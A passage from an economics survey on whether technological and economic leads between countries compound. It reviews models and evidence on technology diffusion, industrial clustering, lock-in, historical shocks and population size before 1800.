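Gontis and Kolinets (2026), in *A Herding-Based Model of Technological Transfer and Economic Convergence*, fitted this second version to productivity data for eleven Central and Eastern European countries, with Germany as the frontier. Their estimates of v range from 8.6% a year in Croatia to 14.9% in Romania, against growth of 3.8% in Germany. These rates look high partly because the data include inflation. They imply that Germany's productivity would settle at about 1.8 times Croatia's and 1.3 times Romania's. All eleven countries are therefore well inside the range where followers keep pace, but they are close to rich countries and have joined the European Union, so they are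 hardly typical of countries that are behind.

### What makes copying faster or slower

Nelson and Phelps thought the speed of copying depended mainly on education. They cited the example of American farmers, saying that the better educated took up new methods sooner. In their model, schooling raises a follower's level of technology but not its long-run growth rate, which remains g. Schooling is also worth more when the frontier moves faster. In the table, raising u from 4% to 8% cuts the ratio from 1.5 to 1.25 when the frontier grows at 2%, but from 2 to 1.5 when it grows at 4%.

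Trade can speed up copying because much knowledge comes built into machines. A factory that buys a machine can use the design without being able to reproduce it. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that some of the learning they measured spread this way. Chip foundries in different countries buy from the same equipment makers, such as the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print circuits onto silicon. When ASML improves a process with one foundry, it can bring the improvement to others. Chip designers that place orders in several countries may also carry knowledge between foundries.

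Other knowledge is tacit: people have it as skill and cannot fully write it down. American entrepreneurs failed to copy British water-powered cotton spinning from descriptions until Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, emigrated and built a working mill within about a year (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025, *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*). Even inside one company, this kind of knowledge takes effort to move. IBM engineers kept chip yields equally high at Burlington in the United States and Sindelfingen in Germany by regularly comparing the two plants in detail, and they credited the result partly to "hard work on both sides of the ocean" (quoted in Irwin and Klenow).

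The leader also has some control over u. It can license its technology, invest abroad and let engineers move, or it can refuse. American firms could not invest directly in Japan in the 1960s and 1970s, so many licensed their chip technology to Japanese firms instead. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. They argue that China has struggled to reach the frontier with policies much like those of other Asian economies because it had less access to foreign technology than those economies, which were American allies.

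The spillover estimates measure how far knowledge spread during decades when many firms had reasons to share it through joint ventures, licences and common suppliers. If companies or governments decided to cut a country off, s and u could both be much lower than in the past.

### When a technology arrives and how much people use it

Nelson and Phelps's model has only one gap between leader and follower. In practice, a country can get a technology late, or get it early and use little of it. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found a way to estimate when technologies arrived in countries with incomplete records. The number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy follows a curve of roughly the same shape in different countries, rising steeply after the technology arrives and then flattening. A country whose curve is still bending sharply must have adopted telephones recently,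 so researchers can estimate the adoption lag from the bend even without a record of the first telephone.

Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (journal version 2018), extended the method to intensity of use, which they inferred from the height of the curve. They applied it to 25 technologies in 139 countries, from the mechanised cotton spindles of 1779 to the internet, which they date to 1983. The adoption lag averaged 42 years but shrank over time, from 130 years for spindles to 49 for the telephone, 14 for mobile phones and 6 for the internet.

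Adoption lags fell faster outside the West. According to their fitted trends, a technology invented in 1820 typically took about 37 years to reach Western countries (a group in which they include Japan) and 79 years to reach the rest. For one invented in 1980, the lags are about 11 and 14 years. If late arrival were the only difference between countries and the frontier grew at 2% a year, Western countries would be ahead by a factor of about 2.3 with the 1820 lags and less than 1.1 with the 1980 lags.

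But incomes did not converge in this way, and Comin and Mestieri attribute this to differences in how intensively countries used technologies. Their trends imply that non-Western countries used a technology invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western ones, and one invented in 1980 only about 25% as intensively. The measure already adjusts for income by assuming that demand for a technology rises in proportion to it, so the gap is not simply due to poorer people buying less. When they let demand rise faster than income, the divergence was only slightly smaller.

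Comin and Mestieri put these trends into a growth model to see how they would affect incomes. The actual ratio of average income in Western countries to that elsewhere rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, nearly a fourfold increase. The model produced a 2.9-fold increase, which they count as 75% of the actual one. The slow arrival of technologies accounted for much of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity of use for the divergence in the twentieth. Their estimates of technology use did not guarantee that the model would reproduce the history of income, so the close match is some evidence for the model.

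The gap in how intensively countries use technology isn't evidence of what caused the divergence. Low intensity of use can come from a lack of roads, scarce credit, taxes or powerful groups that oppose a technology, and Comin and Mestieri do not try to identify which mattered. Some of these could keep a country poor whatever the leading countries did, so the gap may have widened without the early lead compounding.

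The divergence in use may not have been continuous either. The average country in the sample used spindles 83% as intensively as the West, cars 27% and the internet 47%. The gap was widest for technologies from the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and narrower for some later ones. Comin and Mestieri found that a steady decline fits the data somewhat better than a single break around 1860, and that their results for income hold either way. But the trend explains only about a tenth of the variation in use outside the West, so extending it to technologies that are only now arriving would be unwise.

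### Techniques that need skills a country lacks

A technology may also go little used because it requires skills and equipment that a country does not have. Hidalgo and Stojkoski built a model of when such shortages cause countries to diverge. They call each specialised input, such as a particular skill or kind of equipment, a capability. In the simplest version of the model there is just one. Let r be how well supplied a country is with it, from 0 to 1, and q how strongly an activity requires it, also from 0 to 1. Output is 1 − q(1 − r), so a shortage hurts more when the activity is demanding. Countries build up the capability by producing, at a speed proportional to

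(1 − r) × [1 − q(1 − r)]

A country's learning speed depends on two factors. The first is how much it still has to learn, which favours newcomers. The second is its output, which gives it practice and favours experienced countries. In an easy activity (q = 0.2), a newcomer (r = 0) learns at a speed of 0.80 and a more experienced country (r = 0.4) at 0.53, so the newcomer catches up. In a demanding activity (q = 0.9), the speeds are 0.10 and 0.28, so the gap widens. Once q passes one half, the countries that learn fastest are those that already have some of the capability.

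When an activity needs many capabilities at once, small gaps in each can produce a large gap in output. For example, if output is proportional to the product of ten capabilities, a country with 90% of the full level of each produces about 35% of the maximum, while a country with 80% of each produces about 11%. This also helps explain why importing a single missing machine or expert can achieve a great deal in a country that has everything else, but often achieves little elsewhere.

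Hidalgo and Stojkoski compared the model with data on exports by country, payrolls in American cities and employment in Brazilian regions. They ranked places and activities by complexity, inferred from which places specialise in which activities. As the model predicts, simple activities tended to grow fastest in less complex economies and complex ones in more complex economies. But the model's curve explains only 16% of the variation in the trade data and 40% in the Brazilian data, slightly less than simple curves with no theory behind them. The data measure specialisation, not income, so they don't show that countries as a whole are diverging.

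The divergence in this model is temporary, because every country that keeps producing eventually approaches the maximum level of each capability and the leaders run out of things to learn. Hidalgo and Stojkoski expect the divergence to end sooner if the technique becomes easier. Making a short film in 1950 took a rare camera and an editing room, and now a phone is enough. In the same way, a cotton mill stopped needing someone like Slater once its owner could buy the machines ready-made. Hidalgo and Stojkoski have not yet modelled how quickly techniques become easier, so we cannot use the theory to predict how long the leaders would stay ahead.

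## Trade, industrial clusters and lock-in

An early lead in industry can grow even when every country has the same technology, because firms gain from being near their customers and suppliers. A car maker pays less for parts in a region with many parts makers, and those parts makers sell more as more car makers move in. Each firm that arrives therefore makes the region more attractive to the next.

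### Why industry gathers in one place and later spreads

Krugman and Venables (1995), in *Globalization and the Inequality of Nations*, modelled two regions, North and South, with equal workforces and identical technology. Both can produce food with constant returns and manufactured goods with increasing returns. Factories buy many of their inputs from other factories. The regions can trade goods, but workers cannot move between them. Food is free to transport, but a factory must ship t units of a manufactured good for one to arrive, so t = 1 means free transport and t = 2 means that transport uses up half the shipment.

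In the main example, consumers spend 60% of their income on manufactures, inputs from other factories make up half of a factory's costs, and a 1% rise in a product's price reduces its sales by about 5%.

| Transport cost (t) | Where industry settles | Real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Evenly in both regions | Equal |
| 2 | Evenly or mostly in one region, depending on history | Equal, or higher in the industrial region |
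| 1.5 | Mostly in one region | Higher in the industrial region |
| Close to 1 | In both regions again | Almost equal |

When transport is expensive, a factory that moves from South to North gets cheaper inputs, but it faces more competitors there and pays a lot to ship goods to its old customers. It does better by staying, so industry remains spread out.

Cheaper transport makes it practical to supply South from North. Once t falls below about 1.9, an even split of factories is no longer stable. If North happens to have slightly more factories, others move there, and competition for workers pushes up Northern wages. Southern workers become poorer because they now pay freight on most of the manufactured goods they buy.

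If transport becomes cheaper still, being near suppliers saves little, and South's low wages attract factories back. Southern real wages then rise. Northern real wages fall in the main example, but not if consumers spend 70% of their income on manufactures.

The middle stage requires factories to depend heavily on one another. Let a be the share of inputs from other factories in a factory's costs, and b the percentage of sales a product loses when its price rises by 1%. The even split breaks down when t falls below the value that solves

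t^(b − 1) = (1 + a)(b(1 + a) − 1) / [(1 − a)(b(1 − a) − 1)]

With a at 0.5 and b at 5, the right-hand side is 13 and the critical t is 1.9. Lowering a to 0.3 reduces the critical t to 1.42, so transport has to become much cheaper before industry gathers. If factories buy nothing from each other, a is zero and the critical t is 1, so industry never gathers. If b(1 − a) is below 1, industry gathers however expensive transport is.

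Manufacturing also has to be a large part of the economy. If consumers spend half their income or less on manufactures, North can supply the whole world and still have farm workers to spare, so its factories don't have to raise wages. The only income gap then comes from the freight South pays on its imports.

The model limits the gap between North and South. When Krugman and Venables raised a to 0.55, North made all the world's manufactures at any t between 1.28 and 1.85. Northern workers then earn the 60% of world income spent on manufactures and Southern workers earn the 40% spent on food, so Northern wages are 1.5 times Southern wages. After allowing for freight, Northern workers can buy about 1.7 times as much as Southern workers when t is 1.28 and 2.2 times as much when it is 1.85. The lead in output per person opens up once and then stops growing, because nothing in the model makes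 the region with more industry keep inventing or learning faster.

Krugman and Venables offered this history of the world "with tongue firmly in cheek". They thought changes in production technology had probably mattered more than cheaper transport, and their model has no capital that could move to where wages are low. The model does suggest that a leader can prolong its advantage. In the model, a Northern tariff of 33% on Southern manufactures keeps more factories in North, which raises real wages there and lowers them in South. This works only if the rich countries keep trading freely with one another, since they also need each other's inputs.

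### Specialising in goods that teach little

Trade can also widen a gap through learning by doing, the skill that producers gain from practice. In Paul Krugman's 1987 model, a country's productivity in each industry depends on how much it has already produced there. Suppose costs fall by 20% with every doubling of experience, and the follower's wages are 60% of the leader's. The follower can then compete in industries where the leader has up to about five times its experience. It loses the others, and once it stops producing those goods, it stops learning to make them. A temporary tariff can therefore move an industry permanently. A temporary boom in oil exports can do the same by raising wages until other industries can't compete.

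This matters more if producers learn faster when making some goods than others. Robert Lucas's 1988 paper includes a model in which two countries specialise in goods with different rates of learning. Say the leader's productivity rises by 4% a year and the follower's by 1%. The leader's good also becomes cheaper, which passes some of the gain to the follower. If consumers always spend the same share of their income on each good, the price change exactly cancels the productivity difference, and the ratio of the leader's income to the follower's stays constant. If consumers switch readily to whatever becomes cheaper (an elasticity of substitution of 2), the ratio grows by 1.5% a year and doubles in about 46 years. If they hardly switch, the follower's income grows faster than the leader's.

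In Alwyn Young's 1991 model, the learning from making any one good eventually runs out, but experience with it helps a country start on more sophisticated goods. Under free trade, the advanced country makes the newer goods and the follower makes older ones, which offer little left to learn. Compared with no trade, the follower's technology improves no faster and often more slowly, while the leader's improves at least as fast. The follower's consumers may still be better off with trade because their imports keep getting cheaper. India's loss of its textile industry in the nineteenth century is often cited as a possible example of trade slowing a follower's progress.

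In both Krugman's and Young's models, the trap depends on know-how staying inside the country, so it is weaker in industries like chip making, where firms also learn from foreign producers.

### Lock-in to a technology

Increasing returns can also favour a technology over its rivals. Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 in value with each adoption, while technology B starts at 6 and gains 2.

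| Earlier users of the same technology | Value of A to the next user | Value of B to the next user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 10 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 |
| 20 | 30 | 46 |

The first user chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so on. After 20 users, A is worth 30. B would have been worth 46 if all 20 had chosen it, but with no users it is still worth only 6, so no one gains by switching alone. A small accident at the start could have reversed this. If the first three users had picked B for some private reason, B would have been worth 12 to the fourth user and A only 10, so the fourth would have picked B too.

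Intervening later also costs more. At the start, a government that wanted B could make it as attractive as A by paying two users a total of 6 to choose it. After 20 people have chosen A, the government would have to pay 12 new users a total of 156 to achieve the same result.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed more generally that chance events can commit an economy to a technology that may not be the best available. Expectations can strengthen the effect, since people prefer the technology they think others will choose. The increasing returns may come from practice or from compatibility. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of railway gauges, where a railway gains more from a track width when more of its connecting lines use the same width.

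According to a discussion of the theory on FindLaw, lock-in in this sense means being stuck with something worse than a feasible alternative. Showing that people keep using what they already use does not prove it. Arthur's theory is also hard to apply to leads between countries because it concerns technologies, and any country can build railways of the winning gauge. The leading country gains from lock-in only if the winning technology's makers stay within its borders and keep the profits or experience that come from selling it.

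### When experience holds the leader back

Lock-in can even cause a leader to lose its position. *Leapfrogging* (Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon, 1991; journal version 1993) proposed that the leader is overtaken when a major new technology arrives that at first looks worse to experienced producers.

For example, suppose a worker in the leading country makes 12 units a day by the old method and a worker in the follower makes 6. The leader's wages are twice as high, so each unit costs the same to make in both countries. Then a new method appears that lets any beginner make 8 units a day. Switching would raise the leader's cost per unit by half but lower the follower's by a quarter, so only the follower switches. If the follower's workers eventually make 24 units a day with practice, they will produce twice as much as the leader's workers and can earn up to twice the wage.

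The leader's firms are right to stay with the old method at the time, because the benefits of practice with the new one come later and spread to competitors, so a firm that bore the initial loss would not recover it. The reversal also requires a large wage gap, which results from the lead itself, and skill in the old method must be of little use in the new one. If experience with the old method let the leader's workers start the new one at 13 units a day instead of 8, the leader would switch too and stay ahead.

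Brezis and Krugman use the same idea to explain the decline of cities, since a new industry may grow up in new centres instead of established ones. Economic historians have offered similar explanations for Britain's loss of industrial leadership. The theory implies that a lead in experience is safest while technology improves gradually and most at risk when a new method makes that experience obsolete.

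### Bombed cities and portage towns

Economists can use wars and changes in transport to test whether history or geography determines where industry locates. If a temporary shock permanently changes a city's relative size, history matters. A city may instead return to its old relative size, either because its location has lasting advantages or because the shock was too small to have a lasting effect.

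Davis and Weinstein, in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), studied 303 Japanese cities before and after the Second World War. American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in the 66 cities it targeted, killed 300,000 people and left 40% of residents homeless. About 80% of the cities in the sample were almost untouched and served as a comparison. Davis and Weinstein used deaths and destroyed buildings per resident to estimate how much of each city's wartime population change came from bombing, then measured how much of that change later growth reversed. After allowing for pre-war growth, the typical city had recovered about three-quarters of its loss by 1960 and all of it by 1965.

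Government reconstruction money explains little of this recovery. The populations of the worst-hit cities grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. Returning refugees probably don't explain all of it either, because the atomic bombs killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's people and 8.5% of Nagasaki's, and both cities still returned to their pre-war trends, though Hiroshima took somewhat longer.

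Davis and Weinstein also found that Japan's most crowded regions had changed little over much longer periods. The correlation between regional population densities in 1600 and 1998 is 0.76. But the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 18% in 1872 to 41% in 1998, as Japan industrialised. They concluded that geography mostly determines which places are crowded, while increasing returns help determine how crowded they become.

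In *Portage and Path Dependence*, Bleakley and Lin (2012) examined American towns that outlasted their natural advantage. Boats travelling inland had to stop at rapids, where workers carried the cargo overland, a practice called portage. Many of these rapids lie along the fall line, where rivers in the south-eastern United States drop to the coastal plain. Trading towns such as Richmond, Virginia, and Augusta, Georgia, grew up there. Canals and railways then made portage unnecessary. On average, a fall-line county had 13.1% of its river's water-transport workers in 1880 and 2.6% in 1930.

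The towns did not shrink. In 2000, counties near these river crossings had about two and a half times the population density of otherwise similar places in the same river basins. This advantage was about 1.6 times as large in 1950–2000 as in 1790–1870. The Mississippi is too powerful for rapids to form where it crosses the fall line, and no city grew up there. This makes it less likely that some other feature of the fall line attracts people.

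Old buildings don't seem to explain why people stayed, since only a small fraction of today's housing dates from the portage era, and that fraction is lower in portage towns than elsewhere. Bleakley and Lin found no other long-lived asset that explains the pattern, though they couldn't rule one out. They favor the explanation that people and firms want to be near each other and, although many sites would serve equally well, they expect others to choose the old trading town. Portage towns stopped outgrowing places of similar density by about 1930, so their early advantage has lasted but has not kept growing.

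### French cotton under the blockade

The Napoleonic Wars offer a test of whether temporary protection can help a lagging country build an industry. In 1790 France had about 900 spinning jennies (early machines for spinning cotton), compared with Britain's 18,000. Britain banned exports of the machines and the emigration of skilled workers, and French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much as British yarn. From 1803 fighting disrupted Britain's trade with northern Europe, and in 1806 Napoleon declared a blockade of British goods. Smugglers still brought British goods in, mostly through southern Europe, so northern France was much more protected than the south.

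Juhász (2015), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (journal version 2018), used shipping records to calculate how much the route from London to each French department, or district, had lengthened. The average rose from the equivalent of 379 kilometres overland to 1,055, with sea travel counted as much cheaper than land travel. The number of mechanised spindles in the French Empire almost quadrupled between 1803 and 1812, from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, with the largest increases along the English Channel. A department at the 75th percentile of protection is predicted to have added more spindles per person than one at the 25th, by about as many as the average department had in 1812.

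The pattern did not appear in wool or leather, which France traded less with Britain, so a general northern boom is an unlikely explanation. Differences in machinery are also an unlikely explanation, because the kinds of spinning machine that departments used did not follow the pattern either.

The effect outlasted the war. Each spindle that protection had added to a department by 1812 led to about three extra spindles in 1840 and five or six in 1887. The original machines had worn out long before then, since a jenny lasted about ten years. Firms in departments with more spinning also had higher output per worker 30 years later, as one would expect if they learned from their neighbours.

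The wider benefit was less durable. Juhász (2018) found that the protected departments had higher industrial output per person only until the second half of the nineteenth century. France also kept tariffs on British cotton after the war, so the growth of northern spinning doesn't prove that the industry could have survived free trade. Rising French cotton exports suggest that at least some firms could have.

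Juhász warns against using her results to argue for protection today. An article by the American Economic Association reports her view that multinational firms can now move technology and people across borders much more easily, so countries that are behind may not need protection while they learn. She adds that the argument for protection doesn't apply to countries already at the frontier.

### When a temporary advantage lasts

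In Krugman and Venables's model, the same shock can have temporary or lasting effects, depending on trade costs (t) and how strongly firms depend on one another. At t = 3, an even split is the only stable outcome, so any shock wears off. At t = 2, a shock has a lasting effect only if it is large enough to move the economy from one stable pattern to another. At t = 1.5, even a slight advantage grows.

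The Japanese and American results are closer than they first appear, since established cities kept their places in both. Bombing destroyed buildings in Japan but left harbours, plains and people's expectations largely as they were, whereas the end of portage in America removed a town's original reason for existing but left its people and businesses. Only the American case shows that an advantage can outlive its cause, because the advantages of each location in Japan never went away. Bleakley and Lin also point out that Japan's terrain varies more than the flat land around most portage sites, so Japanese firms and residents had fewer equally good places to move to.

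Timing probably also matters. Portage gave towns an advantage while settlers were still deciding where to live, and the blockade protected French spinners before any region of France had a secure lead in the new machines. Japan's cities, by contrast, had already been competing for centuries. A temporary advantage seems most likely to last when it comes early, when several places would do about equally well, and when what people learn stays local. The old pattern is more likely to return when places differ greatly in natural conditions or skills.

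These findings carry over only partly to countries. The city studies measure population, and a larger city does not necessarily have higher output per person. Workers can move between cities in one country, which limits income gaps and lets the larger city keep growing. When borders keep workers out, a successful country's wages rise instead, and the wage gap eventually gives firms a reason to leave. Countries also differ in laws, schooling and government far more than cities in one country do, and these differences can more easily outweigh a brief advantage. But borders can also help preserve a lead by slowing the spread of skills and by allowing governments to impose tariffs, which American cities cannot impose on each other.

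A single industry is also too small to sustain a whole economy's growth for long. If cotton spinning makes up 5% of a country's output, doubling its productivity with the same workforce raises total output by about 5%, once. For the country's lead to keep growing, success in spinning would have to raise productivity in other industries or give the country an early start in the next important one.

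## Size and early development as advantages before 1800

Before 1800, societies differed enormously in size, and some had cities and writing thousands of years before others. If leads like these tend to compound, they had a long time to do so.

### More people, more inventors

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) presents a simple model of how population size could have driven growth in this period. He assumed that everyone is equally likely to invent something, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. Following Thomas Malthus, he also assumed that when technology improves, population grows until income per person falls back to its old level.

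Let N be population and A the level of technology. If land is fixed and output is A × N^(2/3), output per person is A/N^(1/3). It stays constant only if population grows three times as fast as technology. If technology grows at the rate bN, where b is the inventiveness of each person, then

growth rate of N = 3bN

This is the equation g = kY^e from the test for compounding, with e = 1 and population in place of output. If p in the idea production function is 0 instead of 1, population growth still rises with the two-thirds power of population. New ideas make it possible to feed more people, who then have more ideas. Kremer expected this feedback to weaken once incomes rose enough for families to have fewer children.

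He tested the model on estimates of world population going back a million years. The best-fitting line adds 0.52 percentage points of annual growth for every billion people. The table compares the growth this line predicts with actual growth between successive dates in his data.

| Year | World population (millions) | Actual growth per year | Growth on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 5 | 0.03% | under 0.01% |
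| AD 1 | 170 | 0.06% | 0.09% |
| 1500 | 425 | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.02% | 1.58% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.81% | 2.33% |

Early population figures are very uncertain. Kremer's main source puts world population in 4000 BC at 7 million, and another he used puts it at 86.5 million. He found a similar slope with both, and he argued that random errors should hide the pattern rather than create it.

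The bigger problem is that the pattern is much clearer between distant eras than within them. In Kremer's main data, population grew by 0.12% a year in the last thousand years BC and by only 0.04% a year in the next thousand, when there were about twice as many people. Kremer attributes later interruptions to disasters such as the Black Death and the Mongol conquests, and says the trend appears once such shocks average out. That is plausible, but averaging over such long periods leaves few independent observations before 1500. The test also treats the world as a single society, so it can't show whether large societies pull ahead of small ones.

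### Regions that lost contact

Kremer studied regions that could not copy from one another. When the ice sheets melted around 10,000 BC, rising seas covered the land bridges between the Old World (Europe, Asia and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island nearby. Contact almost ceased until about 1500. If the regions began with similar technology and similar numbers of people per square kilometre, the larger ones started with more people and therefore more inventors.

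By 1500, the technology of regions separated by sea ranked in order of their land area. The Old World was ahead, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Mainland Australians came next and lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had fewer tools than they did and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The last people on Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

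Kremer also calculated the population densities his model implies. He started every region at 0.03 people per square kilometre and chose the rate of invention that produces the Old World's actual density in 1500.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.06 |
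| Australia | 7.7 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.02–0.07 | 0.03 |

The model correctly predicts that size makes little difference among small regions and a large difference among large ones. Australia has over a hundred times Tasmania's land but had a similar population density, while the Old World has eleven times Australia's land and had over 150 times its density. But the model predicts only a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. The calculation also needs a rate of invention about six times what the world population data suggest, though Kremer thinks underestimates of the starting population could explain part of the difference.

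If technology had nothing to do with size, the four inhabited regions would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling in this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But other advantages of a large territory could also explain the order. More than half of Australia is desert, and Jared Diamond, whose account of Tasmania Kremer draws on, has argued that Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate. A large landmass is likely to have both more of these species and more inventors, and five cases are too few to separate the two effects.

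Still, this is the best historical evidence that a lead in size can compound, and it comes from regions that exchanged almost no ideas for more than 10,000 years.

### Technology in 1500 and income today

Societies in contact with one another also kept some of their early advantages. *Was the Wealth of Nations Determined in 1000 BC?* (Comin, Easterly and Gong, 2010) records which technologies were present in the territories of more than 100 modern countries in 1000 BC, AD 0 and 1500. The list for 1500 has 24 items, including firearms, paper, steel and ocean-going ships. The paper combines the items into an index from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

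Territories with more technology at one date tended to have more at the next. The technology level in 1500 also predicts income in 2002, but it explains only 18% of the variation in income between countries. The territories of the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had some of the lowest levels in 1500 but are now among the richest countries.

Migration explains most of these exceptions. In *Post-1500 Population Flows and the Long Run Determinants of Economic Growth*, Putterman and Weil (2008) estimated what share of the ancestors of each country's population in 2000 lived in each country in 1500. Comin and colleagues used these shares to give each country the average technology of its residents' ancestors. Most of the American score, for example, then comes from Europe. With this adjustment, the index explains 50% of the variation in income. Moving from 0 to 1 on the index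 is associated with a 26-fold difference in income per person, or a six- to thirteen-fold difference after allowing for climate and access to the sea. The scores for 1000 BC and AD 0 no longer reliably predict income after those allowances.

Comin and colleagues suggest that old technology makes new technology cheaper to adopt, as metalworking did for the printing press. To check that they were not just measuring good government or favourable geography, they compared sectors within the same country. A country whose transport technology was advanced in 1500 relative to its other sectors, for example, still tends to have relatively advanced transport today. A general advantage such as secure property rights would not produce this pattern unless it helped some sectors more than others.

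Conquest probably explains part of the link between technology in 1500 and wealth today. Ships and guns helped Europeans take land on other continents, where the diseases they brought killed much of the population. The settlers' descendants now live in some of the world's richest countries. Here, a technological lead reinforced itself through conquest rather than faster invention.

A lead can also persist without compounding, and the order among the most advanced societies changed. Between 1000 BC and 1500, Western Europe's score rose from 0.65 to 0.94, while the Middle East's fell from 0.95 to 0.70. The index measures use, not invention, so Europe gets full credit for gunpowder, which it learned about from Asia. *Another, Simpler Look*, a reply to Comin and colleagues, compares up to eleven world regions over as much as ten thousand years and finds that their ranking by wealth and complexity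 is stable only for limited periods.

Comin and colleagues also tested Kremer's idea directly. Among countries with the same technology score in AD 0, those with more people at the time scored higher in 1500. But among countries with equally advanced ancestors, one with twice the population in 1500 is about 10% poorer per person today. They point out that a nation may be the wrong unit for counting inventors, especially in recent centuries, when ideas crossed borders more easily.

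### Reversal of fortune

In much of the colonised world, places that were richer in 1500 tended to be poorer later. *Reversal of Fortune* (Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson, 2002) uses the share of people living in towns to estimate how prosperous former European colonies were in 1500. About 9% of people in what is now Guatemala lived in towns, and nobody did in what is now Uruguay. The paper's estimates imply that Guatemala was about 40% richer per person than Uruguay in 1500, and that Uruguay should have been about twice as rich as Guatemala by 1995, which was close to the actual gap.

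The pattern holds across 41 former colonies, and across 91 when population density replaces urbanization as the measure. Leaving out the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand reduces the estimated effect of urbanization by about 40%, but the effect of density by only a sixth. Accounting for climate, natural resources and which country colonized them makes little difference to either result.

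Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the reversal to how Europeans governed. In densely populated, prosperous places, colonisers could profit by taking over existing systems of tribute or forcing people to work in mines and plantations. In thinly populated places, they settled in large numbers and set up laws that protected their own property, which encouraged investment. The United States overtook India and the more urban American colonies only between about 1750 and 1850, as industry spread, so early plunder alone is an unlikely explanation. Among countries that Europeans never colonised, those that were more urban in 1500 still tend to be richer today.

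Acemoglu and colleagues' result shows that dense populations can be a disadvantage when they attract conquerors. They think it also casts doubt on the general claim that density helps growth. But in their account, colonisers' actions did the damage, so the result is weak evidence on whether larger populations invent more.

Chanda, Cook and Putterman (2014), in *Persistence of Fortune*, repeated the analysis with ancestry in place of territory. They confirmed that colonised places that were more developed in 1500 tend to be poorer today, but found that the descendants of more developed peoples tend to be richer. The working-paper version (Chanda, Cook and Putterman, 2013) reports that this persistence remains without the countries where European settlement was heaviest.

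Even the reversal for places depends on how one measures early development. It disappears when Chanda and colleagues use the time since people took up farming, how long a territory had organised states, or the technology index for 1500. Places within countries also often kept their position, as LSE Business Review's *The population centres that Columbus found in 1492 persist as major cities* (2017) describes for the Americas.

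The two results are compatible. Settlers brought skills, laws and trading connections, and ancestry data can't show which mattered most. The original inhabitants of the places that became rich generally did not share in the gains. Acemoglu and colleagues note that much of the native population of North America, Australia and New Zealand did not survive colonisation.

### Why not China?

China is the hardest case for the view that size produces a lasting lead. It had paper, printing and gunpowder before Europe did. In Kremer's data, it had about 330 million people in 1800, while Great Britain's first census counted about 10.5 million in 1801. Yet sustained growth in income per person began in Britain.

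China's lead in numbers over Europe as a whole didn't compound either. The table uses Kremer's regional data.

| Year | China (millions) | Europe (millions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 BC | 42 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 1000 | 66 | 36 | 1.8 |
| 1500 | 110 | 81 | 1.4 |
| 1750 | 225 | 140 | 1.6 |
| 1800 | 330 | 180 | 1.8 |

If each region had relied on its own ideas and followed Kremer's equation, the ratio of China's population to Europe's would have grown from 1.6 to 4.3 by 1750. A rate of invention high enough to raise China's population from 42 million to 225 million would have raised Europe's from 26 million to only 52 million. In reality, Europe could also use Chinese inventions, and wars and epidemics repeatedly set both regions back.

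China's population doubled between 1700 and 1800, while Europe's grew by half. In Kremer's basic model, progress leads to a larger population, so by that standard China was doing well until 1800. But new crops from the Americas contributed to that growth, so it doesn't reflect Chinese invention alone.

Kremer defends the theory by arguing that national size should not matter once technology can spread, even slowly. Belgium, he points out, is rich because it can use technology invented elsewhere, and it has access to the ideas of at least as many people as Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo), which has a far larger population. With this defence, the theory can still hold for the world as a whole, but it no longer predicts that a large country will outgrow a small one.

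A narrower defence treats Europe as one pool of ideas. The economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that European scholars formed a single community that shared its findings by letter and in print. He also says that competition between states made it hard for any ruler to suppress a new idea everywhere. British inventors could therefore build on work from Italy, France or the Netherlands.

China is much less of an anomaly when compared with Europe as a whole rather than with single countries, but Europe still had fewer people. To match China's total output of ideas in 1800, each person in Britain would have had to produce about 31 times as many ideas as each person in China, and each person in Europe as a whole about 1.8 times as many. Population size alone therefore can't explain why Europe moved ahead. The argument also needs a reason why Europeans were more inventive per person or made better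 use of what they knew.

Kremer allows for this by letting inventiveness rise with income. In his model, extra people on the same land reduce income per person, which could leave a crowded country with less total invention. With land's share of output at one-third, this happens only if each person's chance of inventing something rises faster than the cube of income, which is a strong requirement. But income could also differ for reasons other than crowding, and Kremer accepts that political and economic institutions may matter more than population in comparisons of countries over a few centuries.

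Other scholars, including Mokyr, Nathan Rosenberg and L. E. Birdzell, cite China's earlier lead to argue that technological experience alone could not have produced Europe's industrial growth. Mokyr also notes that many advances throughout history did not lead to sustained invention. Comin and colleagues treat China as an unsolved puzzle. Its technology score in 1500 was 0.88, close to Western Europe's 0.94, yet many countries with similar scores are now much richer.

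The Chinese case shows that the most populous country does not always win, but the number of people who share ideas may still matter. A difference of 1.8 in useful ideas per person would have been enough to cancel China's advantage in population, and it is small enough that cheaper books, wider schooling or safer property could each explain it.

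## The Great Divergence after 1800

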